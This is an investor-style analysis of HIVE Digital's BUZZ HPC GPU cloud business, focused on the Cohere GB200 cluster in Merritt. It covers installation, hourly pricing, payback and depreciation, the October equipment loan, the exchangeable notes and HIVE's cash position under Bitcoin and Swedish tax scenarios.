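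In June HIVE said it had "procured" the Nvidia systems, which may only mean that it had ordered them. Its quarterly accounts can help show whether they have arrived, because money paid in advance normally appears as a deposit on equipment and moves to property and equipment once the machines arrive. A nearly complete shipment can still be useless, since the 32 racks cannot work as one cluster without their InfiniBand switches. The GB200 is the older of the two models BUZZ is buying, so a shortage of GPUs is less likely than a late building.

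**Installation.** Hypertec then moves in the racks, each weighing about 1.4 tonnes, connects them to the power supply and cooling pipes, and lays the network cables. With one InfiniBand connection per GPU, the network needs 2,304 links to the first layer of switches, and about as many again to the next layer to run at full speed. With so many connections, swapped cables and dirty fibre ends are common and take days to fix, though these problems rarely become public.

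Technicians usually test the cooling pipes with pressurised gas before adding liquid, which could damage the electronics if it leaked. A drop in pressure indicates a leak. They also flush out debris, which could block the very narrow channels in the cooling plates on the chips. A blocked channel shows up later, when one GPU runs hotter than its neighbours and slows down to prevent damage. The first GB200 racks had trouble with leaks, overheating and faulty connections. Suppliers told the Financial Times in May 2025 that they had solved these problems, which should help a cluster that arrives more than a year later.

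To test the network, engineers send data between many pairs of GPUs and look for links that are slow or keep dropping out. One bad link can slow a training run on the whole cluster, because the other GPUs have to wait for the slowest one at each step.

**Trial runs.** Engineers next run everything at full load for days or weeks, so that weak parts fail before a customer depends on them. Some parts will still fail after that. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs of an older type, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 2,304 would have about one interruption a day. A training run on the whole cluster would have to restart from its last saved point each time. If Cohere is only serving copies of Command A, one failed GPU stops only the copy running on it, and the other copies can take over the work.

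**Acceptance.** The customer runs the contract's tests and signs when the cluster passes. Disputes tend to arise over partial success. If 31 racks work and one does not, the customer might accept the 31 and start paying for them, or refuse to pay until the last one is fixed. The four-block design would make it practical to hand over eight racks at a time, if the contract allows it. For an investor, a HIVE announcement that the machines are "accepted" or "in service" would be much better news than "installed" or "energised", which describe machines that may not be earning anything.

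A full quarter of the Cohere contract should add about $18 million to BUZZ's revenue, which was $7.1 million in the quarter to June 2026. The August contract should add almost the same amount, so if quarterly revenue rises to about $25 million, one of the two clusters is running, but readers would need HIVE to say which. If it rises to about $43 million, both are running.

### Progress by November 2026

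In June, HIVE's target for the Cohere cluster was late 2026 to early 2027. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE-Tochter BUZZ HPC unterzeichnet Vertrag über KI-Cloud-Dienstleistungen* (2026), the German version of its August announcement, reported that about $145 million of contracted annual revenue was on course to start by the fourth quarter of 2026. That sum includes the Cohere contract, so the target no longer extended into early 2027.

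June's range is safer to use because it was specific to this cluster, whereas the August date covered two contracts. HIVE also had a reason to favour the earlier date, since it could not reach its year-end goal of $200 million in annualised GPU cloud revenue without the Cohere cluster.

In October HIVE Digital Technologies announced the loan for most of the hardware. Equipment lenders often release money as machines arrive, so the timing is consistent with delivery in the last months of the year, but it does not show that any racks had reached Merritt. By 10 November, Basis Desk was reporting on HIVE's next project, a ten-year colocation deal still under negotiation in Boden, and on a target of $700 million a year from high-performance computing by 2028. These plans are for other sites and later years, so they are not evidence of progress in Merritt.

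The cluster was probably financed but not yet in service. It could start before the end of December only if Bell finished the expansion by about autumn or BUZZ put Cohere's racks in the existing hall. A start in the first quarter of 2027 looks more likely. A delay into the spring would be consistent with the first Merritt building and with BUZZ's Winnipeg cluster, which was two months late despite having less than a quarter as many GPUs.

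HIVE's accounts for the quarter to 30 September are too early to include revenue from the cluster, but they can show how much HIVE had paid towards equipment. The accounts for the quarter to 31 December, due around February 2027, are the first that could include revenue from Cohere's use of the cluster. An announcement from Bell that the expansion is open would be an earlier sign. If Bell hasn't announced this by February, HIVE will probably miss its target unless Cohere is using the existing hall.

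## How to work out the price per GPU-hour and the payback time

The Cohere cluster will earn about $3.63 per GPU-hour, meaning the use of one GPU for one hour, if the customer pays for every hour of the three-year term. The hardware costs $165 million. At the operating margin that HIVE's management has forecast for another of BUZZ's clusters, the contract would return that sum in 34 to 36 months, just before it ends or just as it does. Whether HIVE makes a profit therefore depends largely on what three-year-old GPUs can still earn. (All amounts here are in US dollars.)

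### From the contract's value to an hourly price

Three years contain 26,280 hours, so 2,304 GPUs provide about 60.5 million GPU-hours. Dividing $220 million by that number gives $3.63 per GPU-hour. The later total of $225 million would give $3.72, but it includes storage and connectivity, so $3.63 is a better estimate of the rent for the GPUs alone.

This is the price per reserved hour. Cohere's cost per hour of use will be higher, because some GPUs will stand idle at night or between jobs. If Cohere kept them busy 70 per cent of the time, each hour of use would cost it about $5.19. The customer might also pay more than BUZZ receives. If HIVE's total is what remains after Bell takes a 5 per cent share, the customer pays about $3.82 per reserved hour.

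Counting every hour of the term seems to be normal for such contracts. Cohere's agreement with Boost Run, which Compute Forecast values at $525.6 million over roughly five years, works out at exactly $12,000 an hour over the 43,800 hours in five years. The two companies probably reached the total by multiplying an hourly price per GPU by the number of GPUs and by all of those hours. The price per GPU-hour is unknown because the number of GPUs is not public. An hourly total of $12,000 would rent 3,000 GPUs at $4 each, or about 3,300 at the Merritt price.

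Two other contracts allow a comparison. Alpha Compute, a small GPU cloud company, has a two-year contract with an AI laboratory for 504 GPUs in a hydropowered Canadian data centre, according to Rallies' *Alpha Compute Wins $32.2 Million AI Contract*. Axe Compute, another small provider, has a three-year, $260 million contract for 2,304 GPUs, the same number as in Merritt.

| Contract | GPUs | Term | Total value | Price per GPU-hour |
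|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZZ, Manitoba | 504 B200 | 2 years | $30 million | $3.40 |
| BUZZ, Cohere cluster | 2,304 GB200 | 3 years | $220 million | $3.63 |
| Alpha Compute | 504 B200 | 2 years | $32.2 million | $3.65 |
| BUZZ, August contract | 2,016 GB300 | 5 years | $350 million | $3.96 |
| Axe Compute | 2,304 B300 | 3 years | $260 million | $4.29 |

The B200 is a Blackwell GPU that usually comes in servers of eight, without the links that join 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. The B300 and GB300 are later versions with about 50% more memory. The August price is based on the 2,016 GPUs in HIVE's announcement. With the 2,088 that Kilic mentioned in June, it would be $3.83 per GPU-hour.

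The newer chips cost more to rent, and Cohere's price is close to what others pay for the older ones. It might be slightly low, since a GB200 rack can do things that separate servers can't. Longer commitments normally earn a discount, but the August customer pays 9 per cent more than Cohere despite signing for two more years, apparently because the better chips outweighed any discount. Differences of a few per cent mean little, because one contract may include storage and support that another bills separately.

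Public list prices are much higher. In 2025 CoreWeave listed GB200 GPUs at $10.50 an hour on demand, which means the customer can stop at any time. It offered discounts of up to 60 per cent for advance commitments, which would bring the price down to as little as $4.20. Companies such as Silicon Data and Ornn publish daily indexes of GPU rents, but these mainly follow short rentals, so they are a poor guide to a three-year price. A fair comparison would at least match the chip and the length of the rental. HIVE can reach its $220 million at $3.63 an hour, which is an ordinary price compared with other long contracts.

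### Two prices for the Manitoba cluster

The Manitoba contract is a useful check on HIVE's figures because its machines are already running. Kilic's figure of $30 million over two years works out to $3.40 per GPU-hour, but a price of $2.90 has also appeared for the same cluster. At that price, the contract would be worth $25.6 million.

Currency does not explain the gap between $2.90 and $3.40. If the $30 million were in Canadian dollars, the price would be about US$2.45, well below both figures. Storage and connectivity are unlikely to explain it either, because they add only about 2 per cent to the Cohere contract, whereas $2.90 is 15 per cent below $3.40.

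The cost of space and power could roughly account for the difference between BUZZ's GPU rental income and the $2.90 per GPU-hour. Servers with 504 B200 GPUs draw up to 0.9 megawatts. The property firm CBRE put the average asking rent in the main North American data centre markets at about $184 per kilowatt a month at the end of 2024, and Kilic said BUZZ pays Bell 20 per cent below market. At those rates, space would cost $3.2 million to $4 million over two years, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $1 million. Subtracting these costs from the GPU rental income leaves $2.83 to $2.92 per GPU-hour. The $2.90 may therefore be what BUZZ keeps after paying for the site, although it could also be an earlier quote that the final contract replaced.

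BUZZ's revenue fits a price of $3.40 per GPU-hour better than $2.90. It rose by 52.1 per cent to $7.1 million in the quarter to 30 June, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE meldet für Q1 2027 einen Umsatz von 79,1 Millionen Dollar* (2026), an increase of about $2.4 million. HIVE attributed the growth to the Manitoba cluster, which started in May. Even if all 504 GPUs ran from 1 May, they would have earned only $2.1 million by the end of June at $2.90, against $2.5 million at $3.40. This is not conclusive, because the rest of BUZZ's business may have grown too, but the increase is roughly what we would expect from the contract's value, which gives some reason to trust the method.

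### What the hardware costs

Sterling takes the $165 million price of the Cohere cluster from HIVE's October loan announcement. That works out to about $71,600 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the racks and presumably of the network.

The machines for the August contract cost about $185 million, or $91,800 per GPU, according to The Block. That is 28 per cent more per GPU than the Cohere cluster. The newer chip explains part of the difference. The August machines also have a faster version of InfiniBand and storage from VAST Data, and the price includes warranties, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $350M AI Cloud Deal for NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Warranties for a five-year contract probably cost more than those for a three-year one.

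The two sums may not cover the same things. HIVE's $225 million of revenue includes storage, but HIVE mentions only a cluster of GB200 GPUs when describing the $165 million. If storage, spare parts or installation are extra, the full cost is higher. British Columbia's 7 per cent provincial sales tax could add about $12 million if it applies and HIVE has not already counted it. A cautious reader might therefore also test a cost of $180 million.

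The payback time depends heavily on the cluster's cost. At the August contract's price per GPU, the Cohere cluster would cost $211 million, and HIVE could not earn that back from the contract in three years at any margin it has forecast.

### Whether the forecast margin is realistic

HIVE's management has forecast an EBITDA margin of 75 to 80 per cent, but for another cluster. If BUZZ earned the same margin on $73.3 million of yearly revenue at Merritt, its operating costs there would be between $14.7 million and $18.3 million. The margin is probably calculated after Bell's rent, since Kilic counted colocation among the operating costs in Winnipeg. It is less clear whether any share of the revenue that Bell takes is also deducted.

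A rough estimate from the site's needs gives a similar result:

- **Space.** The cluster needs up to 4.6 megawatts for computing. At 20 per cent below CBRE's average rent, that costs about $8.1 million a year.
- **Electricity.** With cooling and losses, the site draws up to 6 megawatts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $2.6 million a year.
- **Bell's share.** If Bell takes 5 per cent of the revenue, that is another $3.7 million a year.

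These costs add up to $14.4 million. A margin of 80 per cent would leave only about $300,000 for staff, software, insurance and repairs, which is too little. A margin of 75 per cent would leave about $3.9 million, which seems workable for 32 racks. If Bell charges rent but takes no share, 80 per cent becomes realistic. The rent is the least certain part of this estimate, because CBRE's average is for much smaller spaces and a tenant taking a whole hall may get a better rate.

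Colocation can cost far more, as Boost Run's accounts show. Compute Forecast reports that Boost Run spent $10.56 million on colocation leases in its latest quarter, or 34 per cent of its $31.14 million revenue. Its margin could therefore not have been above 66 per cent, even with no other costs. The comparison is somewhat harsh because Boost Run was growing fast. Its colocation costs had risen by 576 per cent in a year and its revenue by about 270 per cent, and it was probably paying for space that did not yet hold working machines. BUZZ could end up in the same position if its rent in Merritt starts before Cohere's payments do.

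The margin for a cluster such as Merritt also normally leaves out the cost of running the company around it, which HIVE's shareholders still bear. HIVE's quarterly selling, general and administrative expenses rose from $5.8 million to $9 million over a year, and Mugglehead reports that the company attributed the rise mainly to its investment in high-performance computing. The increase amounts to $12.8 million a year, or about 7 per cent of the $180 million a year that BUZZ expects from its three clusters and its other rentals.

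### How long the contract takes to pay for the cluster

Payback time is the cost of the hardware divided by the yearly operating profit it generates. At a margin of 75 per cent, the Cohere contract generates $55 million in operating profit a year, so the $165 million hardware cost takes exactly three years to recover. At 80 per cent, the yearly profit is $58.7 million, which shortens the payback to just under 34 months and leaves $11 million above the hardware cost by the end of the contract.

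That calculation ignores interest. If BUZZ repays its $129 million loan in equal monthly instalments, interest at 9 per cent adds about $19 million over three years. The costs per GPU-hour then look like this:

| Per GPU-hour | At an 80% margin | At a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $3.63 | $3.63 |
| Operating costs | $0.73 | $0.91 |
| Hardware, spread over three years | $2.73 | $2.73 |
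| Interest | $0.31 | $0.31 |
| Shortfall | about $0.13 | about $0.31 |

Over the whole contract, the shortfall is $8 million to $19 million. HIVE would still own the cluster, so it breaks even if the machines are worth 5 to 11 per cent of what they cost when the contract ends. That is a low value for three-year-old equipment that still works. But breaking even is a poor result for HIVE after putting its own money at risk for three years, and any real profit has to come from what the GPUs earn or sell for after Cohere's term.

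The August contract is much safer in this respect. Its machines cost $185 million and bring in about $70 million a year, so at the same margins they pay for themselves in 3.3 to 3.5 years, and the customer is committed for five. At those margins, the contract would earn $78 million to $95 million more than the hardware cost over the full term, before interest. The customer also pays a deposit of about $35 million, which reduces the amount HIVE has to fund at the start but probably does not add to the total, since a deposit of this kind normally counts towards later bills.

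The August customer has promised to pay $3.96 an hour in years four and five, whatever the market price is then. Cohere has made no public promise for those years, so HIVE takes the risk that rents fall. Investors can compare BUZZ's contracts by dividing each one's revenue by the cost of its hardware. The result is 1.3 for the Cohere contract and 1.9 for the August contract.

### Depreciation and residual value

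Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, which the company estimates. The estimate has a large effect on reported profit. Suppose the cluster has a margin of 75 per cent and therefore an operating profit of $55 million a year before depreciation. With a useful life of three years, depreciation would also be $55 million a year, and HIVE would report no profit before interest and tax. With a useful life of five years, depreciation would be $33 million a year, leaving a profit of $22 million, although the cash would be the same.

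Companies differ on the useful life they assume for this equipment. CoreWeave has used six years for its GPUs and Nebius, a Dutch competitor, four. In 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly. If HIVE chooses five or six years, its first accounts from Merritt could look healthy even though the contract will barely have paid for the machines when it ends. Readers can find the useful life in the accounting notes to HIVE's annual report and redo the calculation with three years.

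Residual value is what the equipment is worth at the end of a given period, either to sell or to keep renting out. BUZZ's lender does not depend on it because the loan ends when the contract does. HIVE therefore keeps all the residual value and bears all the risk.

### Will three-year-old GPUs still earn money?

The best evidence that they will comes from the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before Blackwell. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that nobody would want that generation even for free once Blackwell was shipping in volume. Rents fell for a while, but the research firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026, more than three years after the chip came to market. CoreWeave also said in late 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000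 H100s at within 5 per cent of the original price.

Customers keep renting older chips when there aren't enough new chips, or when their work doesn't need new ones, as with Cohere's Command A. A company whose model already works on rented machines may prefer renewing the rental to moving everything to new machines.

Some lenders are also willing to rely on income from older GPUs. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts that last about three years on average. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) contrasts this with the company's earlier loans of this type, which relied on contracts that ran until the debt was due. The lenders will be repaid in full only if CoreWeave can renew the contracts, find new customers or use other money. BCR Publishing's *Lambda closes US$926m GPU-backed term loan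 B at SOFR plus 300bp* reports that Lambda's loan runs to the end of 2030, with repayments that follow both the customer's payments and the useful life of the GPUs. That implies a useful life of at least four years.

Lenders charge for the risk, however. CoreWeave pays 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate, on the August loan, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). It paid 2.25 points above SOFR on the floating-rate part of an earlier $8.5 billion loan, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. The 3.25-point difference partly reflects the earlier loan's investment-grade rating and a change in market conditions, but lenders clearly treated rent after year three as less reliable than rent under contract.

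Newer Nvidia systems are the main threat to that rent. Nvidia releases a new generation or a major update about once a year. In January 2026 it said that Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, could cut the cost of running some models to as little as a tenth, though that is a manufacturer's best case. Customers ultimately pay for work done, so if a new GPU does four times as much work per hour, a GB200 has to rent for about a quarter of the new GPU's hourly price to compete. The Cohere contract will end around the start of 2030, when Rubin and probably at least one later generation will be widely available.

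Limited power and space make the problem worse in Merritt. The Cohere cluster will nearly fill its hall, and British Columbia rations new electricity connections for data centres. If newer machines could earn much more from the same few megawatts, BUZZ or Bell might want to replace the old ones even if they were still making money. Where electricity and space are plentiful, an owner can keep old GPUs running beside new ones as long as the rent from the old GPUs covers their running costs.

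A fall in rent also reduces profit by more than the same percentage, because most of the running costs stay the same. Suppose that running the cluster still costs $16.5 million a year after the contract ends, the middle of the range that HIVE's forecast implies, and that BUZZ sells 85 per cent of the hours:

| Rent per GPU-hour after year three | Yearly revenue | Yearly operating profit |
|---|---|---|
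| $2.40 | $41 million | $25 million |
| $1.80 | $31 million | $14 million |
| $1.20 | $21 million | $4 million |

At $2.40 per GPU-hour, which is close to the H100's price in March 2026, one more year would cover the shortfall left by the contract and produce some profit. At $1.80, breaking even would take six to sixteen months. At $1.20, it would take two to nearly five years, by which time hardware failures would probably be more common. Below about $0.96, HIVE would lose money by running the cluster.

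BUZZ's existing business shows that old GPUs can keep earning rent for years, though it may be very little. In the first quarter of 2026, before the Manitoba cluster started, the business earned about $4.7 million from roughly 5,400 GPUs. That averages around $0.40 per GPU-hour, including the hours when nobody rented them. HIVE bought many of these chips to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that stopped using GPUs in 2022, and they were far less powerful than a GB200 even when new.

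Investors have become more nervous about companies that rent out GPUs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a week in October when shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 per cent and the yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 per cent. He also reports that Nvidia has made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, including promises to buy computing capacity. Such promises can keep rents up for a time by adding a buyer, but they also help companies finance more GPUs, which will later compete with BUZZ's.

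A rent above $1.20 in early 2030 seems more likely than not, given how well H100 rents have held up. HIVE would then recover its costs and make a modest profit. But H100 rents held up during a shortage of computing, and nobody can know whether the shortage will last another three years.

### How cost, margin and delay change the payback

The table below uses the June contract value of $220 million and leaves out interest. The 65 per cent margin reflects Boost Run's high colocation costs. Payback time is counted from the planned start date. Payback times longer than the contract assume the same rent continues after it ends, which is optimistic. The last column assumes a fixed end date, so a three-month delay costs BUZZ about $18 million in revenue.

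| Hardware cost | EBITDA margin | Payback | Payback after a three-month delay | Left at the end of the contract | Left if the delay shortens the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $165 million | 80% | 34 months | 37 months | $11 million | –$4 million |
| $165 million | 75% | 36 months | 39 months | $0 | –$14 million |
| $165 million | 65% | 42 months | 45 months | –$22 million | –$34 million |
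| $180 million | 80% | 37 months | 40 months | –$4 million | –$19 million |
| $180 million | 75% | 39 months | 42 months | –$15 million | –$29 million |
| $180 million | 65% | 45 months | 48 months | –$37 million | –$49 million |

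## How to check that HIVE can pay for the hardware

HIVE has to buy the Cohere cluster before it can earn anything from it. The money comes from a loan of about $129 million, which HIVE arranged in October 2026, and from the convertible notes it sold in April. Together they cover the $165 million price, so a lack of funds is unlikely to stop this cluster. HIVE is more likely to run short on its other projects, above all the $185 million cluster for the August contract. (Amounts are in US dollars.)

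### How the April notes work

Lenders who buy convertible notes accept little or no interest, because the right to swap the notes for shares gives them a chance to profit if the shares rise. HIVE's notes are strictly "exchangeable" notes, because a subsidiary in Bermuda issued them and holders would receive shares in the parent company. Lourdesamy (2026), in *Hive Plans US$75M Raise With Zero-Interest Notes as Shares Slide*, reported that HIVE's shares fell sharply when it announced the plan. Demand for the notes was strong all the same, and HIVE sold $115 million of them. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Digital Announces Closing of Private Offering of US$115 Million* (2026) gives the main terms:

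- The notes pay no interest and fall due on 15 April 2031.
- Each $1,000 of notes can become 389.5029 HIVE shares, which works out at about $2.57 a share.
- That price was 17.5 per cent above the share price of $2.185 on 16 April.
- When holders exchange their notes, HIVE can give them shares, cash or a mixture.

If HIVE settled every note in shares, it would issue about 44.8 million new shares (115,000 × 389.5029). Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026) reports a loss of $78.7 million, or 29 cents a share, for the September quarter, which implies that HIVE had roughly 271 million shares. Settling the notes would therefore increase the number of shares by about 17 per cent. Someone who owned 1 per cent of HIVE before the settlement would own about 0.86 per cent afterwards.

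HIVE spent $19.8 million on a hedge against this dilution, called a capped call. Under this contract, financial institutions pay HIVE cash if its shares rise above $2.57. If the shares are at $4 when holders exchange their notes, the holders receive shares worth $179 million in place of a $115 million debt. If the hedge covers the same number of shares, as is usual, it pays HIVE the difference of $64 million. HIVE could use that to buy back 16 million shares, leaving 28.8 million new ones instead of 44.8 million. The payment stops growing once the shares reach the cap of $4.92, when it is about $105 million. HIVE's Frank Holmes praised the notes' "conversion premium of 125% with the capped call", but that figure refers to the cap, not the $2.57 price at which holders can exchange their notes for shares.

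Noteholders who converted now would give up a claim to $2.57 in cash for a share that closed at $1.81 on 9 November, so dilution is not an immediate concern. If the price stays that low, HIVE will have to repay the $115 million in 2031. The notes carry a 0 per cent rate, but HIVE received only about $109.5 million after fees, or $89.7 million after also paying for the hedge. Repaying $115 million five years after receiving $89.7 million is equivalent to paying interest of about 5.1 per cent a year, which is still less than the 9 per cent HIVE pays on a loan backed by GPUs.

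HIVE sold a second set of notes in June, for $130 million, also at 0 per cent. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Digital closes $130 million private placement of 0% exchangeable senior notes* reports that they are due on 1 July 2031 and have an exchange price of $4.83, with a $15.7 million hedge capped at a share price of about $8.53. These notes could be exchanged for another 26.9 million shares. The two sales left HIVE with about $200 million after fees and hedges. Unless the shares recover, HIVE will have to repay $245 million within three months in 2031, more than a year after the Cohere contract ends.

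HIVE Digital Technologies said in June that it was buying Cohere's racks with "a portion" of the money it raised from notes in April. That is still accurate, because with the October loan in place, HIVE has to find about $36 million for the cluster, or 40 per cent of what it raised from the notes after costs. But HIVE had said in April that the money would go to general corporate purposes, data centres and equipment such as GPUs, so it was not reserved for this cluster.

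### What the October loan costs each year

The loan that HIVE Digital Technologies announced in October is for the Cohere cluster. The announcement's headline mentions only an expansion of sovereign AI infrastructure, which could describe either of the clusters planned for Merritt. Sterling, using the version HIVE filed with the US securities regulator, reports that the loan pays for GB200 GPUs costing $165 million and that revenue from the Cohere contract will repay it. The August contract uses GB300 GPUs, which cost $185 million.

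BUZZ Alpha Cloud, the HIVE subsidiary that will hold the GPUs, signed the loan on 27 October with a lender that HIVE has not named. HIVE says the loan covers 80 per cent of the cost, but the loan is $129 million and the cost is $165 million, which is closer to 78 per cent. The rate is fixed at 9 per cent for three years. Each payment covers interest and part of the sum borrowed, so BUZZ Alpha Cloud will owe nothing at the end of the loan.

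If the payments are equal and monthly, the standard formula gives their size:

payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here L is the $129 million loan, r is the monthly interest rate of 0.75 per cent and n is the 36 months. The payments come to about $4.1 million a month, or $49.2 million a year. Over five years, the length of the August contract, the same loan would cost about $32 million a year. The shorter term means that loan payments take up about two-thirds of the roughly $73.3 million a year that the Cohere contract brings in before operating costs.

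| EBITDA margin | Operating profit a year | Left after loan payments | Profit ÷ payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $58.7 million | $9.4 million | 1.19 |
| 75% | $55.0 million | $5.8 million | 1.12 |
| 65% | $47.7 million | –$1.6 million | 0.97 |

The last column is the debt-service coverage ratio. The loan requires HIVE to keep this ratio above a level it has not disclosed. Lenders to projects with contracted revenue commonly ask for 1.2 or more, and the cluster would fall just short of that even at a margin of 80 per cent. Either this lender accepted a lower ratio, it expects a higher margin, or the payments are not equal. A borrower that falls below its required ratio usually has to keep cash in the project instead of passing it to its owner, and in bad cases the lender can demand early repayment.

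The lender can claim the GPUs and BUZZ HPC's shares in BUZZ Alpha Cloud. BUZZ HPC has also given a guarantee, which Sterling reports is limited. If the Cohere contract collapsed, HIVE could lose the cluster and the $36 million it had put in, but this lender apparently could not claim its Bitcoin mines. The separation also helps the lender, since a fall in Bitcoin's price would not reduce payments from the Cohere contract.

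A delay in the customer's payments is a more immediate danger. HIVE expects delivery towards the end of the fourth quarter of 2026. If loan payments began on delivery and the customer's payments began three months later, HIVE would need about $12 million from elsewhere. BUZZ's existing business could not cover this, because it brought in about $97,000 a day in August, according to HIVE's figures in Pulse 2.0, and the loan payments would be about $135,000 a day. Many lenders allow interest-only payments at first to deal with this problem, but HIVE has not said whether its lender does.

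### What the accounts say about HIVE's own money

HIVE's financial year ends on 31 March, so its first quarter of fiscal 2027 ended in June 2026. Some news sites use calendar quarters, so "Q3 2026" can mean either the quarter to December 2025 or the quarter to September 2026. The figures below come from TheEnergyMag, Sterling and Basis Desk.

| | Quarter to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
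|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $79.1 million | $84.9 million |
| From Bitcoin mining | $72.1 million | $76.0 million |
| From computing services | $7.1 million | $8.8 million |
| Bitcoins mined | 1,004 | 1,070 |
| Net loss | $142.9 million | $78.7 million |
| Large non-cash charge | $84.7 million for Swedish tax | $31.2 million write-down of mining machines |

HIVE's losses were large compared with its revenue, but much of each loss did not involve spending cash in that quarter. Without the two charges in the table, HIVE would have lost $58.2 million in the first quarter and $47.5 million in the second. Much of the remainder is probably depreciation, which doesn't use up cash either. However, a miner that doesn't replace its machines will soon earn fewer coins.

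HIVE's adjusted EBITDA, its own measure of operating profit before depreciation and certain other items, was $13.4 million in the June quarter. At that rate, it would total about $54 million a year, or a third of the price of the Cohere cluster. Mining helps keep the company running, but it could not have paid for this hardware in time.

Investors provided the money instead. Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that HIVE held $14.1 million in cash and 481 bitcoins at the end of December 2025. By 30 June its cash had risen to $208 million. The two note sales raised about $200 million after costs, and sales of new shares raised another $31.1 million in the June quarter, which together exceed the entire cash balance. HIVE had little digital currency left to sell by then. Its holdings were worth $11.2 million, or roughly 150 bitcoins at that quarter's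 average price.

HIVE can keep selling shares, but this has become an expensive way to raise money. It issued 9.86 million shares for that $31.1 million, an average of $3.16 each. At $1.81, it would have to issue 17.2 million to raise the same sum. A count of 237.7 million shares appeared beside HIVE Digital Technologies' *Hive's Buzz, Dell enter deal for AI infrastructure* (2025) in November 2025. The September figure of about 271 million is 14 per cent higher, and no notes have yet been exchanged for shares.

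### What a Bitcoin slump or a lost tax appeal would do

In the September quarter HIVE earned an average of $71,003 for each bitcoin and spent $45.6 million on electricity. If nearly all of that electricity went to mining, each coin cost about $42,600 in power, and mining earned $30.4 million after the power bill. A 40 per cent fall in Bitcoin's price would reduce that to zero. A 30 per cent fall, to about $49,700, would cut revenue by $22.8 million a quarter and leave $7.6 million, which is less than the company's quarterly overheads of about $9 million. HIVE would recover some of the lost revenue if other miners switched off their machines, because Bitcoin's software would then make coins easier to earn.

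The tax dispute is over value-added tax (VAT) in Sweden. A business pays VAT when it buys equipment and can normally claim it back if it charges VAT on its own sales. The Swedish Tax Authority says HIVE's subsidiaries should not have claimed back the VAT on mining machines. After losing in the Court of Appeal, HIVE recorded the $84.7 million provision, which is an estimate of what it will probably have to pay, but it still disputes the bills.

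A final defeat in the tax dispute would add little to HIVE's reported losses, because the provision has already reduced its profit. But HIVE would then have to pay an amount that could equal about 41 per cent of the cash it held in June. The claims are against the Swedish subsidiaries, and a parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's tax. HIVE would find it hard to leave Sweden, though, because it hopes to earn about $45 million a year from an AI data centre in Boden.

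A rough budget helps to compare these risks. HIVE had $208 million of cash in June. The Cohere cluster costs it $36 million, and converting a site in Toronto into a Tier III data centre costs about $35 million. If HIVE can borrow 80 per cent of the price of the August cluster, the customer's $35 million deposit covers most of the rest and HIVE pays only about $2 million. That leaves about $135 million.

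| What goes wrong | Cost | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | $135 million |
| HIVE pays the Swedish tax in full | $85 million | $50 million |
| Bitcoin is 30% lower for a year | $91 million | $44 million |
| Both of these happen | $176 million | –$41 million |
| HIVE gets no loan for the August cluster | $148 million | –$13 million |

The budget assumes that HIVE's other activities neither generate nor use cash. This is slightly pessimistic for the existing business, but it leaves out HIVE's expansion in Paraguay. HIVE may also have paid for some of the equipment before the end of June, in which case it has more cash left than the table shows.

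HIVE could survive either a Bitcoin slump or a lost appeal without new money. If both happened, it could cover the $41 million gap by selling about 23 million new shares at $1.81 each, which would increase the number of HIVE shares by 8 per cent. It would probably need to sell more, because shares in Bitcoin miners tend to fall with Bitcoin.

Without a loan for the August cluster, HIVE would be about $13 million short even if nothing else went wrong, with no cash left to run the company. The Block reports that HIVE intends to pay for the cluster with the deposit, the June notes and equipment loans. The October loan covers none of it, so the two things to check are whether HIVE has taken a second loan of roughly $150 million and how much cash its latest filing shows at 30 September.

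### Whether the shares are cheap or the company is overstretched

HIVE was worth about $490 million in November, at $1.81 a share. It had signed GPU contracts worth about $600 million that year, and its mining business still had revenue of about $300 million a year. Analysts who call the shares cheap can make a reasonable case from these figures. HIVE's September revenue also beat the average forecast of $79.4 million, and its computing revenue was 71 per cent higher than a year earlier.

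The comparison with contracted revenue, however, makes HIVE's position look better than it is. Hardware, running costs and interest are likely to absorb all the revenue from the Cohere contract, and the August contract should leave less than $100 million before interest. Brokers' price targets also call for some caution, because brokers can earn fees from the companies their analysts rate. The law firm Walkers, in *Advising on HIVE Digital's US$130m private offering of exchangeable senior notes* (2026), names Cantor Fitzgerald as representative of the firms that bought HIVE's June notes to resell them.

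HIVE's present plan looks affordable if it gets a second loan, for the August cluster, although sceptics can point to how much it is trying to do at once. Basis Desk reports that HIVE plans to spend up to $493 million on high-performance computing over 36 months and had spent $145.3 million by the time of its November filing, which leaves about $348 million. The October loan, a similar loan for the August cluster and the customer's deposit would cover about $312 million of that.

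HIVE's longer-term target is much harder to pay for. It wants GPU cloud revenue to reach a yearly rate of $700 million by late 2028, up from its target of $200 million for the end of 2026. If each extra dollar of yearly revenue required as much hardware spending as it does in the two Merritt contracts, HIVE would have to buy another $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion of equipment. A 20 per cent down payment would be $225 million to $265 million, about half of what the company was worth in November. Raising that by selling shares at $1.81 would heavily dilute existing shareholders.

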